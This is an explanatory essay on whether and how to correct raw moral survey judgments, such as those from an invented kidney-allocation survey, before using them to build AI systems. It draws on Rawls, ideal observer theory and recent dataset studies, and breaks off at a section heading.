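# Idealizing human moral judgments before using them as evidence for AI values

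## What raw moral judgments are and what it means to idealize them

A raw moral judgment is a verdict as the respondent gave it, before anyone deletes or corrects it. Idealizing moral judgments means moving from these verdicts towards the ones people would give under better conditions, for example with the relevant facts, with full attention or without prejudice. Philosophers call a verdict formed under such conditions a considered judgment. The difference now matters in practice because researchers collect thousands of moral verdicts and use them to build AI systems that rank patients, rate harmful text or answer ethical questions. Some researchers use the verdicts as given, while others propose to correct them first.

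Take an invented case. A hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it, and it asks 1,000 members of the public to choose. Patient A has waited six years, would gain about 12 years of life from the transplant, and once had a skin cancer that is now in remission. Patient B has waited two years and would gain about 16 years of life. The description also mentions that Patient A belongs to a religious minority. Patient B wins, 520 to 480. Now suppose someone could see how each respondent arrived at an answer:

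| What the respondents did | People | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked at random | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Took "in remission" to mean that A was dying of cancer | 120 | 20 | 100 |
| Voted against A out of dislike for A's religion | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Gave the opposite answer when the same case came up again | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| None of these | 600 | 350 | 250 |

B gets the kidney if all the answers count, but A gets it comfortably if only those in the last row do. The random clickers and the people who reversed themselves hardly affect the result, because each group splits evenly. B wins because of the 180 people whose misreading or prejudice favored B, and dropping either the misreaders or the prejudiced is enough to give A the kidney. People who run a real survey have only the 1,000 answers and must infer the rest of this table.

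### The data, and how they get into a machine

The kidney question is a forced choice between two options. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a survey of this kind, with 60 pairs of hypothetical patients in each session. Every patient had eight features, including the number of child dependents, the years of life a transplant would add, drinks per day before diagnosis and past violent crimes. Forced choices are easy to analyse, but they hide hesitation by recording it as a preference. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, studied what people do when they can also choose to flip a coin, and found that people took this option at a fairly even rate across the scenarios.

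Ratings on a scale are another common form. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected 15,000 ratings from 100 people, who scored the harmfulness of 150 prompts to an AI system from 0 to 100. The scale captures degree, which a forced choice cannot. But people use numbers differently, so two people who think a prompt is equally harmful may rate it 70 and 40.

Raw moral judgments also include right/wrong labels on short stories. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples. In one part, a narrator describes something they did, and the label records whether the act was clearly wrong. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) used longer stories, some 32,000 anecdotes from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, with about 625,000 verdicts from other users.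 The dataset keeps the vote counts for each story, so it shows how divided those users were.

All three forms reach an AI system either as weights in a fitted choice model or as training labels. With labels, developers show a language model a description of a case and tune it until its output matches the human verdict. Dickerson and colleagues did this with 3,960 kidney choices by 132 people, and the most improved model went from predicting 58% of people's held-out choices to 77%. Jiang and colleagues, in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgments from existing datasets without changing the crowdworkers' verdicts. Chatbot developers use ratings and choices similarly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train one model to predict which answers raters prefer, then tune the chatbot to score well with that model.

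A fitted choice model is simpler. It is a formula that predicts choices, and a computer adjusts the numbers in it until the predictions come as close as possible to the choices people made. In the usual version, the Bradley-Terry model, every patient $i$ has a score $p_i$, and the chance that a respondent picks $i$ over $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which 100 people compare each pair among three patients. They choose patient a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times, and b over c 58 times. With a's score fixed at 1.00, the best-fitting scores are 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. Those scores predict counts of 64, 71 and 59. The predictions are slightly off because two adjustable scores have to fit three results.

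The model can also give a weight to each feature instead of a score to each patient. Keswani and colleagues write it like this:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{choose } A)}{P(\text{choose } B)} = \sum_F \beta_F \,(A_F - B_F)$$

Here $A_F$ and $B_F$ are the two patients' values on feature $F$ (such as years on the waiting list), and $\beta_F$ is the weight on that feature. If the weight on waiting time is positive, each extra year a patient has waited shifts the odds towards that patient. If the hospital asked about many pairs of patients with varying religions and included prejudiced respondents' answers, the fitted model would have a negative weight on A's religion, and the calculation would treat it like any other weight.

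Weights like these can change who gets treated. Freedman and colleagues had 289 people judge all 28 pairings of eight patient profiles, then put the resulting weights into an algorithm that matches donors with patients. They used the weights only to break ties between sets of matches with the same number of transplants. Even so, in simulations the algorithm matched the most favoured profile (30 years old, rarely drinks, otherwise healthy) nearly twice as often as the least favoured. They present this as a proof of concept and do not advocate using the weights in a real exchange.

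### Exclusion, adjustment and re-elicitation

There are three ways to idealize a set of answers. The first is exclusion, which means deleting respondents or answers. If the hospital could identify its 100 random clickers and drop them, B would still lead, 470 to 430. Keswani and colleagues removed everyone who failed an attention check, a survey item with a known right answer, which left 1,227 of their 1,410 participants. Researchers can also exclude cases. Hendrycks and colleagues had several workers relabel each short story and threw out the stories with low agreement. They kept long stories from an online forum only if at least 95% of voters agreed.

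Adjustment keeps the respondent and estimates what the answer would have been without the distortion. Of the 600 people with no known problem, 350 chose A. The 120 who misread the cancer note split 20 to 100 in their raw answers, but applying the same proportion to them gives 70 to 50 for A. The new total is 530 to 470 for A. This assumes that the misreaders are otherwise like everyone else, but people who worry more than most about wasting a kidney might be more likely to see the word "cancer" and stop reading.

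Re-elicitation means asking people the question again under better conditions and using their new answers. The hospital writes to the 120, explains what remission means, and asks them to choose again. Suppose 90 reply, of whom 36 pick A and 54 still pick B. If the hospital counts those answers and leaves out the 30 who never replied, A wins by 496 to 474. The margin is much narrower than with the adjustment, which estimated that 70 of the 120 would choose A, whereas most of those who replied chose B. Where it is affordable, re-elicitation looks like the best of the three methods, since it replaces a guess about people with something they said. But it costs more, it loses the people who don't write back, and the wording of the explanation can push people towards an answer.

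### What there is to correct

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, list the usual sources of error in moral judgment, including ignorance, inattention, confusion and bias, and add that people judge the same act differently on different days. They call these errors because most people already do. People cite ignorance or prejudice when they criticize someone else's judgment, so correcting for either applies a standard that the respondents themselves accept. Most of what researchers try to correct falls under four targets, and each needs its own kind of test.

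Inattention is the least controversial flaw to correct for. A respondent who ignores an instruction to tick "Patient B" on a particular screen was not reading that screen. Passing this check is weaker evidence that a respondent paid attention throughout, since a person can read one item and skim the next.

To detect ignorance, the hospital could quiz people on what remission means. But a wrong answer does not show that the mistake decided the person's verdict, since 20 of the 120 people who misread the term chose A anyway. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest giving participants different amounts of information and checking whether their judgments change. If a person's verdict changes when they learn a fact, and they agree that the fact is relevant, the first verdict depended on not knowing it. The cancer example is realistic. Freedman and colleagues used skin cancer in remission as a patient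 feature, and they note that anyone making such choices in earnest should get expert advice on the prognosis.

The most defensible definition of bias is the influence of a feature that the respondent would say should not count. Researchers can test for it by changing the patient's religion, for example, while holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the respondent's choices shift. This works well for features that nearly everyone rules out, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report that the vast majority of their participants ruled out race, gender and religion. The test works badly when people disagree about whether a feature should count. When Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people to name features that ought and ought not to matter, 80 responses listed age as a feature that ought to matter and 10 listed it as one that ought not to. The smaller group would consider a preference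 for the younger patient a bias. Researchers therefore have to decide which features should not count before they can run the test, and for a feature like age that is a moral decision.

Researchers can detect inconsistency without such a list or an outside standard of truth by showing people the same case again and checking whether they give the same answer. They call the result response stability. Keswani and colleagues showed each participant six of their cases twice in every session, shuffling the order of the features and the side of the screen so that people would not recognize them. Interpreting a changed answer is harder. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, sort unstable ratings by likely cause and recommend a different treatment for each. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They call that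 a non-attitude, meaning that there was no opinion to measure, and would exclude it or give it less weight. Another rater scored a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a preference the rater formed on the spot, since the reply can look balanced or evasive, and they would improve the question and interpret the answers with caution. A third possibility is that the survey itself confused people, in which case the survey needs fixing. The sorting is partly a matter of judgment, and they applied it to only 44 cases, but the distinction seems right. Stability also doesn't show that an answer is sound, since a person can apply the same prejudice every time.

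In the invented survey, the people who reversed themselves split evenly, so removing them changed nothing. In real data, removing inconsistent people can change the result. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the *PluriHarms* raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, and that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of the 13-point gap may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to disagree with themselves and so will look consistent. If so, filtering for consistency also selects, to some extent, for people who give high harm ratings.

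### Evidence of what is right, or a record of what people want

How the hospital should treat a doubtful answer depends on why it is running the survey. It might want evidence of what is right, on the assumption that informed and fair-minded people are more likely than not to judge correctly. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take this view. They would build an AI to predict the verdicts of an ideal observer, an imagined judge who is informed, rational and impartial. They treat those verdicts as evidence of what is right, but don't claim that the verdicts make it right. Or the hospital might want to learn what the public prefers, because the public pays for the service and has to live under its rules. The Moral Machine website gathered millions of choices about whom a driverless car should spare, and its team defends this second use in Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics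 (and How to Do So Responsibly)*. They want policymakers to know what the public thinks and to be ready for its reaction, but they don't want engineers to code the results into cars.

The random clickers' answers should be removed on either view. The answers from the 60 people who dislike A's religion are worthless as evidence about who should get the kidney, but they accurately record what those people want, and a hospital that deletes them will misjudge how the public will react to its decision. The hospital can and should still refuse to act on what these people want, but it should report that it is overruling them rather than delete their answers during data cleaning.

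The people who reversed themselves raise the opposite problem. Each single answer from them is poor evidence, but if they are torn between the two patients, a record of what people want should show that. It should also show disagreement between people. Hendrycks and colleagues had good reason to discard contested stories, since they wanted to test whether a language model knows the verdicts most people share. But the remaining stories would be a poor record of public morality, because they contain almost no dissent, meaning minority verdicts that people give attentively and would stand by.

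In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) doubt that a machine can report people's moral judgments without also prescribing. They argue that a model trained on people's verdicts can at best mimic the population that supplied them, and that average opinion is no substitute for ethics. Yet when such a model labels an act wrong for a user, it is prescribing, whatever its makers intended. This seems a fair complaint against Delphi, which gives verdicts. It applies less to a tool that shows a surgeon that 58% of attentive respondents chose A and leaves the decision to the surgeon.

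Correcting judgments by appeal to what is right carries its own risk. Suppose the hospital's designers believe that only years of life gained should matter, and that the 350 careful respondents who chose A did so because A had waited longer. The designers could classify any concern for waiting time as a bias and exclude everyone who showed it. That would leave 250 careful respondents, all of whom chose B, but the designers would have learned nothing from the survey because their own assumption produced the result. Excluding people who clicked at random does not carry this risk. Most real corrections fall between these two cases, and the central question is how far correction can go before the data no longer affect the conclusion.

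## Philosophical arguments for trusting only some moral judgments

The hospital can throw out random clicks without moral philosophy, but to discount a verdict that someone gave attentively, it needs a reason to think that people judge right and wrong better under some conditions than others. Moral philosophers have two well-developed accounts of those conditions. John Rawls and his followers start from people's actual judgments, filter them, and look for principles that fit the remaining ones. Ideal observer theorists describe a judge under ideal conditions and ask how that judge would react.

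### Rawls's tests for judges and for judgments

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between people's conflicting interests. He took inductive logic as his model, where philosophers work out the rules for weighing evidence by studying how sensible people already weigh it. The equivalent in ethics is to study sensible people's moral judgments, so he first had to say who counts as sensible.

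Rawls calls them competent moral judges. They have at least normal intelligence, and they know what an average person knows about the world, plus the particular facts of the case. They are reasonable, in that they follow the evidence, look for reasons on both sides, stay willing to change their minds and make allowance for their own biases. They also have "sympathetic knowledge" of the interests at stake, which means that they have had such interests themselves or can imagine having them, and that they weigh each one as carefully as if it were their own.

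Rawls deliberately leaves judges' conclusions out of his definition of a competent judge. He hopes to support moral principles by showing that competent judges' verdicts fit them, and the argument would be circular if he defined a competent judge as someone who accepts those principles. The hospital designers who excluded everyone who cared about waiting time made this mistake.

Competent judges can still judge badly when they are frightened or have a stake in the result. Rawls therefore sets seven more tests for the judgment itself, and counts a judgment as considered only if it passes them. The last column applies them to the invented kidney survey.

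| What Rawls requires | His reason | Who would fail |
|---|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for the verdict | Fear obstructs justice | Few people, if the survey is anonymous |
| The judge does not stand to gain from it | So does partiality | Anyone with a relative on the waiting list |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary and fairly easy one | People have had a chance to reflect on familiar problems | Nobody here, but everyone in a survey about hypothetical patients |
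| The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and all concerned have had a hearing | Without the facts, a just decision is luck | The 120 who misread "in remission", and arguably everyone, since neither patient gets a hearing |
| The judge feels certain | Verdicts that seem right to the people giving them are more worth studying | Anyone who would rather have flipped a coin |
| Competent judges agree on similar cases, at different times and places | Disagreement among competent people undermines confidence in any of their answers | Probably everyone, since the careful respondents split 350 to 250 |
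| The judge did not consciously apply an ethical theory | A principle cannot be tested against verdicts it produced | A utilitarian who calculated which choice does the most good |

The requirement of agreement is the most damaging. Rawls calls it stability, but it is much broader than the response stability that Keswani and colleagues measured, because it covers different people as well as the same person on different days. If a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and a third cannot say, Rawls counts none of their verdicts as considered. Hendrycks and colleagues applied a similar rule when they kept only the forum stories on which 95% of voters agreed. Starting with agreed cases is reasonable when looking for principles, much as a scientist calibrates an instrument on known quantities, but the hospital wants guidance on a case that divides people, and this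 test would remove all the dissent along with the noise.

After filtering moral judgments, Rawls seeks what he calls an explication, a set of principles that a competent person could apply to the same cases to reach the same verdict on each. A fitted choice model does something comparable with weights, although Rawls wanted a small number of principles in ordinary language. Besides a good fit, he also required that competent judges be able to accept the principles after open discussion, and that the principles help with cases that already trouble people, such as the justification of punishment.

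Finally, people must sometimes give up a considered judgment that conflicts with a principle. In Rawls's example, people often blame someone for a trait the person could not have chosen to be without. When someone points out that this breaks a rule they accept, many withdraw the blame and keep the rule. So Rawls thought even a judgment that had passed every test could turn out to be wrong. He hoped one could also find the cause of the error, such as a factual mistake or a narrow bias, but he did not insist on it.

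### Tests that already contain moral views

Most of these tests concern how a person formed the verdict. The hospital could check whether respondents knew the facts, or had a relative on the list, without having any opinion about who should get the kidney.

The sympathy test differs in that it assumes a moral position, because weighing every interest as if it were one's own means treating other people's interests as deserving equal care. A respondent who thinks foreigners' interests count for less will fail this test, however calm and well informed they are. The result also depends on whose interests are considered. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* discusses this problem in connection with Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century economist and philosopher, who thought people judge well when they imagine how an impartial spectator would see them. In a slaveholding society,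 a spectator could be fair among slaveholders and never consider the slaves. Ben-Moshe's answer is that "all concerned" must mean all the people an action affects. That is surely right about slavery, but it is a moral answer, and someone still has to decide whether animals count.

Rawls points out that open-mindedness and respect for evidence, which are part of reasonableness, help in every kind of inquiry. But a respondent who accepts a prohibition because of religious authority and will not reconsider it also fails the test of reasonableness, and that respondent may regard obedience as the reasonable attitude.

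Rawls replies that he chose all these characteristics because experience connects them with coming to know things, and because people of any race or class can have them. This is a good reply for knowledge and intelligence but a weaker one for sympathy, because nobody can measure whether sympathy improves moral judgment without already having some view about which judgments are good. A hospital can test whether its explanation of remission improved people's understanding of cancer, but it has no similar test for whether imagining the patients' lives improved people's verdicts.

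### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls replaced the long list with a shorter one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people making a considered judgment should have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. For instance, they should be reasonably well informed, and should not be upset, frightened or in a position to gain. Rawls still set aside hesitant judgments. But the method was now a way for an individual to work out a defensible view, and it no longer required other judges to agree.

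Rawls also gave revision a much larger role in 1971 than in 1951. In 1951, one of his several tests of a principle was whether people would give up a considered judgment that conflicted with it. In 1971, he made revision in both directions the core of the method. People adjust their principles to fit their judgments and their judgments to fit their principles until the two agree, a state he called reflective equilibrium. Even a firm conviction, such as the belief that religious intolerance is wrong, is only a "provisional fixed point".

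Suppose a survey asks which of two patients should get a kidney. For two pairs of patients, one respondent chooses whoever would gain more years of life. For a third pair, the same respondent chooses the patient who would gain fewer years but has waited much longer. All three choices fit the principle "choose the patient who gains more years, unless the other has waited at least four years longer". If the respondent stops there, they have reached a narrow reflective equilibrium, in which principles match initial judgments with at most minor corrections. A Harvard course handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), presents the narrow method as a series of steps and lists filtering the initial judgments as the second, before anyone proposes a principle.

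To reach a wide reflective equilibrium, the respondent would also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from outside ethics, including psychology and economics. One rival principle is a lottery that gives every patient an equal chance, and one argument for it is that counting years gained always puts old people last. The respondent might then give up the verdicts on the first two pairs, which the narrow method would have kept. Rawls admitted that nobody could consider every principle and argument, so in practice people compare a few serious candidates.

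Norman Daniels, who did most to develop wide reflective equilibrium, held that a background theory can strengthen a principle only if the theory rests on something other than the judgments that already support the principle. Otherwise the respondent counts the same evidence twice. Some critics think this requirement is unnecessary, since anyone who tests a principle on enough cases will discover whether it fits only by accident.

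### The ideal observer

The other tradition begins with a judge who does not exist. Roderick Firth gave it its best-known modern form in a 1952 article, "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". On Firth's account, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The summary that EPFL, a Swiss university, hosts online lists what the observer must be like:

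- omniscient about nonmoral facts
- omnipercipient, which means able to imagine every fact and experience vividly
- disinterested, with no personal stake
- dispassionate
- consistent
- normal in all other respects

Firth limits the observer's knowledge to nonmoral facts because an observer who already knew the moral facts would make the definition circular. Rawls leaves verdicts out of the definition of a competent judge for the same reason. Firth conceded that this observer is far from any human being, remarking that a plausible description "will be a partial description of God".

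Philosophers use ideal observers to make two claims that are easy to confuse. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, states the stronger claim, that acts are right because an ideal observer would favor them. On this view, if the observer would give the kidney to A, that makes A the right choice, and the observer cannot be mistaken. The weaker claim is that the observer's verdict is very good evidence, because the observer is in the best position to tell whether A is already the right choice. As the previous section noted, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make only the weaker claim.

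On the weaker claim, a researcher can drop any condition that doesn't make judges more reliable, and other evidence could outweigh the observer's verdict. On the stronger claim, the conditions define what is right, so changing the list may change which acts are right. A survey designer choosing exclusion criteria would then have to settle major questions about what is right.

### Whether filtered judgments deserve any trust

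The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer distrusts moral judgments because he suspects that they derive from discarded religions, warped attitudes to sex, and customs that once helped groups survive. He advised that "it would be best to forget all about our particular moral judgments". In 2005 he applied this view to two well-known cases. People tend to accept diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but reject pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Singer explained the difference by arguing that human emotions evolved when people could kill by pushing but not by switching tracks. He argued that how long a method of killing has existed should make no moral difference.

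Richard Brandt raised a more general objection in 1979, that a person's confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think the belief credible. If the starting beliefs have no credibility, making them consistent does not add any, and reflective equilibrium could produce a coherent set of false beliefs. Keeping only the judgments people make when they are calm, informed and disinterested does not obviously help, since those judgments may still reflect inherited prejudice. Reflection may not help much either. In a 2015 experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

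Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) adapt Rawls's method to public survey data in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. They reply that moral theories also depend on intuitions, and that anyone who ignores the public's intuitions will probably rely on those of a few philosophers, whose lives and personalities may be unusual. They hold that an intuition gives a moral view some support unless the intuition turns out to come from prejudice, and that it carries more weight when people in many cultures share it. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, had defended Rawls against Singer similarly, arguing that Rawls relies on consensus among competent judges and that everyone has to appeal to a moral consensus at some point.

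This seems a good answer to Singer, because the claim that the age of a method of killing does not matter is also a moral intuition, though a more abstract one. Brandt's objection is harder to answer. Everyone must start from intuitions, but that does not make intuitions credible, and people across the world could agree because they share an evolutionary history, which is the source Singer warned about. Singer's argument gives the hospital a further reason to test for influences that respondents would themselves rule out.

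Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium can accept this too, by treating Singer's evolutionary story as a background theory and revising their judgments in light of it. Singer complains that a method flexible enough to absorb every criticism is "close to vacuous". T. M. Scanlon, one of its main defenders, largely accepts the charge but points out that the method forbids ruling a class of judgments in or out before reflection begins. That may be enough for a philosopher, but the hospital has to decide which answers to count, and the only guidance it gets from the method is to consider all the arguments.

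Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue in "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010) that even the belief that killing people at random is morally required can pass as a considered judgment. The person who holds it may be informed, calm and confident, with nothing to gain. Kelly and McGrath would admit only judgments that people are justified in holding. Most defenders of reflective equilibrium reject this restriction, because deciding in advance which moral beliefs are justified would require the moral conclusions that reflection was supposed to supply. They compare the believer in random killing to a scientist with an unshakable belief in creationism, whose findings will be unreasonable even if the scientist seems to follow correct procedure. Scanlon adds that one can accept that someone reflected conscientiously and still deny that the resulting principles are justified.

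These replies successfully defend the method as an account of how to think, but they do little to help someone clean a dataset. Some of the 60 people who voted against A because of A's religion could be well informed, calm, and sure of themselves. Their votes would meet the 1971 conditions. The 1951 tests would exclude these votes, but only through the sympathy requirement, which includes a moral view about whose interests count. A filter based only on how people form their judgments will therefore miss some prejudice, so reliably excluding it requires a moral test. Since nearly everyone agrees that religion shouldn't count, the hospital should use a moral test for it and say so openly.

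### Whether an ideal judge is possible, and why anyone would want one

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) questioned whether one person could hold all the information that an ideal judge needs. They were writing about theories on which your own good is whatever you would want for yourself if you were fully informed. The difficulty also applies to moral judges, who need to know what each option would be like for everyone it affects.

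Sobel observes that not knowing about other lives is part of what some lives are like. A woman who grew up Amish and knows little about what else her society offers has an experience that someone who remembers many other lives cannot have. Living the lives one after another would not solve the problem, because each would affect how the next was experienced. Someone could instead forget each life before starting the next and then recover all the memories at once, but it is unclear whether they would be in any state to compare them. Rosati argues that how people respond to information depends on their personality. Someone altered enough to appreciate every possible life might no longer be the same person, and it is unclear why the altered person's preferences should have authority over anyone else's.

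The natural reply is to require less of the judge. Ben-Moshe thinks that Firth's observer is too far removed from human sensibilities, and prefers Smith's impartial spectator, whom people construct from their experience of judging and being judged. Rawls's competent judge likewise needs only ordinary knowledge and the facts of the case. The hospital can meet that standard by explaining remission and perhaps what life on dialysis is like. But someone must then choose which facts to present. A vivid description of six years on dialysis would probably win votes for A, while a description of the four extra years of life that B would gain might win votes for B, and both could be accurate.

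Critics have also doubted that humans could find out what an ideal observer would think. Kawall answers that we can predict a reaction without sharing the viewpoint behind it, as zoologists predict how bats will behave without having echolocation. He adds that we don't need certainty, and that we can be confident an ideal observer would condemn torture. But most people's raw judgments about torture already agree. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, whose version of the objection Kawall discusses, expects people's estimates of the observer's reactions to differ just as their ordinary judgments do. That seems likely for A and B, since most people who chose A would probably predict that an ideal observer would choose A too.

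In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asks what could justify relying on the reactions of a calmer, better-informed judge instead of an actual one. People prefer a working thermometer to a broken one because the room has a temperature whatever the thermometer shows. Similarly, it makes sense to prefer calm, informed judges if there are independent moral truths and such judges are better at detecting them. Philosophers who think that the judge's reactions make acts right cannot give this explanation, because on their view there is no independent truth to detect. They need another reason to choose informed reactions over the ones people actually have. Enoch suspects that they idealize only to avoid embarrassing results, such as a prejudiced crowd's reactions making its prejudices right.

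Sobel replied in 2009 that to prefer something is to prefer it as it really is, so a preference based on a false belief about something is not really a preference about that thing. On this view, the respondents who rejected A because they thought A was dying were not really choosing between A and B. This seems right, and it justifies correcting factual mistakes without assuming any independent moral truth. It does not justify correcting for prejudice, because the 60 respondents who disliked A's religion had no false belief about what that religion was.

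Smith's theory helps address the problem of prejudiced moral judgments. As Ben-Moshe presents it, people want to deserve approval as well as receive it. They notice that the people who judge them are sometimes ignorant or have a personal stake, so they imagine a judge who is neither ignorant nor personally involved. On this account, idealization arises from ordinary social life and is not something the theorist adds to save the theory. Ben-Moshe does not claim that this refutes philosophers who believe in independent moral truths. The account also leaves a gap, since some people are content with approval from people who share their prejudices.

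Given Enoch's challenge, how the hospital can justify correcting people's verdicts depends on what it wants to learn from them. If it wants evidence of what is right, it can argue that the correction makes the verdicts more reliable, though this assumes that there is a right answer. If it wants to know what the public prefers, it needs a different justification, and the best one is that respondents themselves would want the correction.

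### No agreed list of conditions

Even philosophers who accept reflective equilibrium disagree about which judgments to filter out. Rawls wanted to discard hesitant judgments. Joseph Raz objected that low confidence makes a judgment likely to be rejected during reflection but is no reason to exclude it from the start. Carl Knight also rejects the confidence requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the worry with an example in which a confidence filter would keep a person's firm far-right views but discard their weak, ill-defined pull towards equality.

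Knight also doubts the safer-looking rule of excluding errors, even in the minimal form that bars only judgments with factual or logical mistakes. The general objection to such rules is that people should work out during reflection what counts as an error or a justification. David Lewis was even more permissive. He regarded both intuitions and philosophical theories as opinions, and thought a philosopher's task was to bring them all into equilibrium.

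Much of this disagreement is about timing. Philosophers who would admit a mistaken judgment at the start expect the person to correct it later, after learning the facts and hearing the arguments. Survey respondents usually answer only once, so unless the researchers ask them again, any mistaken judgments that were included go uncorrected and those that were filtered out are never considered.

The choice can also change who gets the kidney. If the hospital followed Lewis and dropped only the random clickers, who expressed no opinion, B would lead by 470 to 430. Under the 1971 conditions, it would also drop the misreaders and the people who reversed themselves, and A would lead by 350 to 310 even if it kept all 60 prejudiced respondents. The 1951 tests require agreement, so under them the hospital might have no verdicts left to count.

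## Two proposed procedures for correcting public moral judgments

In 2021, two groups of ethicists each proposed a procedure that a hospital could use to correct its survey. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want software to make the corrections, while Savulescu and colleagues want a panel of people to test public opinion against moral theories.

### Artificial Improved Democracy

A transplant surgeon told Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg about a 3 a.m. phone call. A kidney donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon had a few minutes to choose a recipient, with no time to read the patients' charts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would like that surgeon to have a program that predicts the choice the surgeon would make when rested, informed and unbiased. If the prediction matches the surgeon's first thought, the surgeon can be more confident. If it differs, the surgeon has a reason to stop and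 think, but still makes the decision.

They would build such programs for the public too, and they call the general method Artificial Improved Democracy. It has seven steps, shown here for kidneys:

1. Researchers ask the public or experts to describe moral problems in the area. The kidney team had already picked its problem, which is that there are too few kidneys for the patients who need them.
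2. They ask which features of a patient should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not. The second question brings out influences that people themselves regard as biases.
3. They edit the answers by merging duplicates, clarifying vague ones and adding features that ethicists have proposed but respondents forgot. Editing can let in the researchers' own biases, so they show the new list to fresh respondents and ask what to add or remove.
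4. They construct pairs of patients in which the relevant features conflict. One patient might have a longer life expectancy and the other more children.
5. They ask who should get the kidney in each pair. They do not simply ask how much each feature should count, because people seem to be better at naming relevant features than at weighing them.
6. They fit a model to each person's choices. Because the model uses features that people named, its weights can sometimes be read as that person's reasons.
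7. They test the model on new pairs and improve it.

The third step produces three lists of features. In the team's early results, almost everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of a successful transplant should count. The list of rejected features included wealth and political beliefs, along with race and religion. People disagreed about criminal record, mental health and number of dependents, so these went on the list of controversial features.

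After all seven steps, a model still predicts raw judgments, including mistaken ones. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore propose a further correction for each main source of error.

To correct for bias, the researchers would hide the features that people reject. A respondent who never learns the patients' religion cannot directly base a choice on it. But other features can stand in for the hidden one, as a postal code does for race or wealth. The researchers would check for this by comparing how often black and white patients get the kidney when their other features are equal, then adjust the model to remove any gap. That check requires data on race, so somebody has to keep that data even though respondents and the model don't see it.

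For ignorance, they would vary how much information participants get, as the first section described, and use the shift in verdicts to predict what everyone would choose if informed. They offer no formula, but the choice model from that section extends easily:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{choose } A)}{P(\text{choose } B)} = \sum_F (\beta_F + \gamma_F k)\,(A_F - B_F)$$

Here $k$ is 0 for respondents who got no explanation and 1 for those who did, and $\gamma_F$ is how much the explanation changes the weight on feature $F$. Suppose the weight on a past cancer is −1.2 without an explanation of remission, and the explanation raises it by 0.9. If two patients differ only in that one once had cancer, the model predicts that 23% of uninformed respondents will choose that patient. Setting $k$ to 1 for everyone gives the corrected verdict, 43%.

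This is adjustment, and it has the usual weakness of that method. Because $\gamma_F$ is an average, some of the people it is applied to might not have changed their minds at all. Researchers could avoid this by explaining remission to everyone and asking again, but that would be re-elicitation, and they would no longer need the prediction.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would detect confusion by varying how much information people have to take in, either describing each patient with three, six or nine features or showing many patients at once. If a respondent puts great weight on drinking when there are nine features but not when there are three, the long description may have overwhelmed them, and the model should predict what they would say without the overload. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that confusion is hard to tell apart from sensitivity to context. In their example, a patient's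 children might count for less if the patient had a conviction for child abuse, which a three-feature description could easily leave out. This correction can therefore work against the previous one, since a simple way to make a choice less confusing is to withhold facts.

The last correction is for the effects of order and wording. When people judge a case differently under two descriptions, the program would predict the verdict of a person who had seen both.

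They argue that these procedures hold people to their own standards. They compare moral judgment to speech, in which a slip of the tongue does not show what grammar the speaker knows. A verdict someone gives while tired or misinformed may likewise not show what that person values. They concede that their suggestions are "far from conclusive" and that they did not test all of them. They claim only that nothing in principle prevents researchers from gathering the necessary data.

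The defense works well for ignorance, since hardly anyone wants to choose a patient because of a misunderstanding. It works less well for bias, because the list of rejected features comes from the majority. Of the 60 respondents who disliked A's religion, those who also said that religion should not count would be corrected by their own standard, but those who said that it should count would be overruled by the majority's. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that researchers could exclude such features "on other grounds as well", but they don't say what those grounds are, and presumably they would have to be moral ones.

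### Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice

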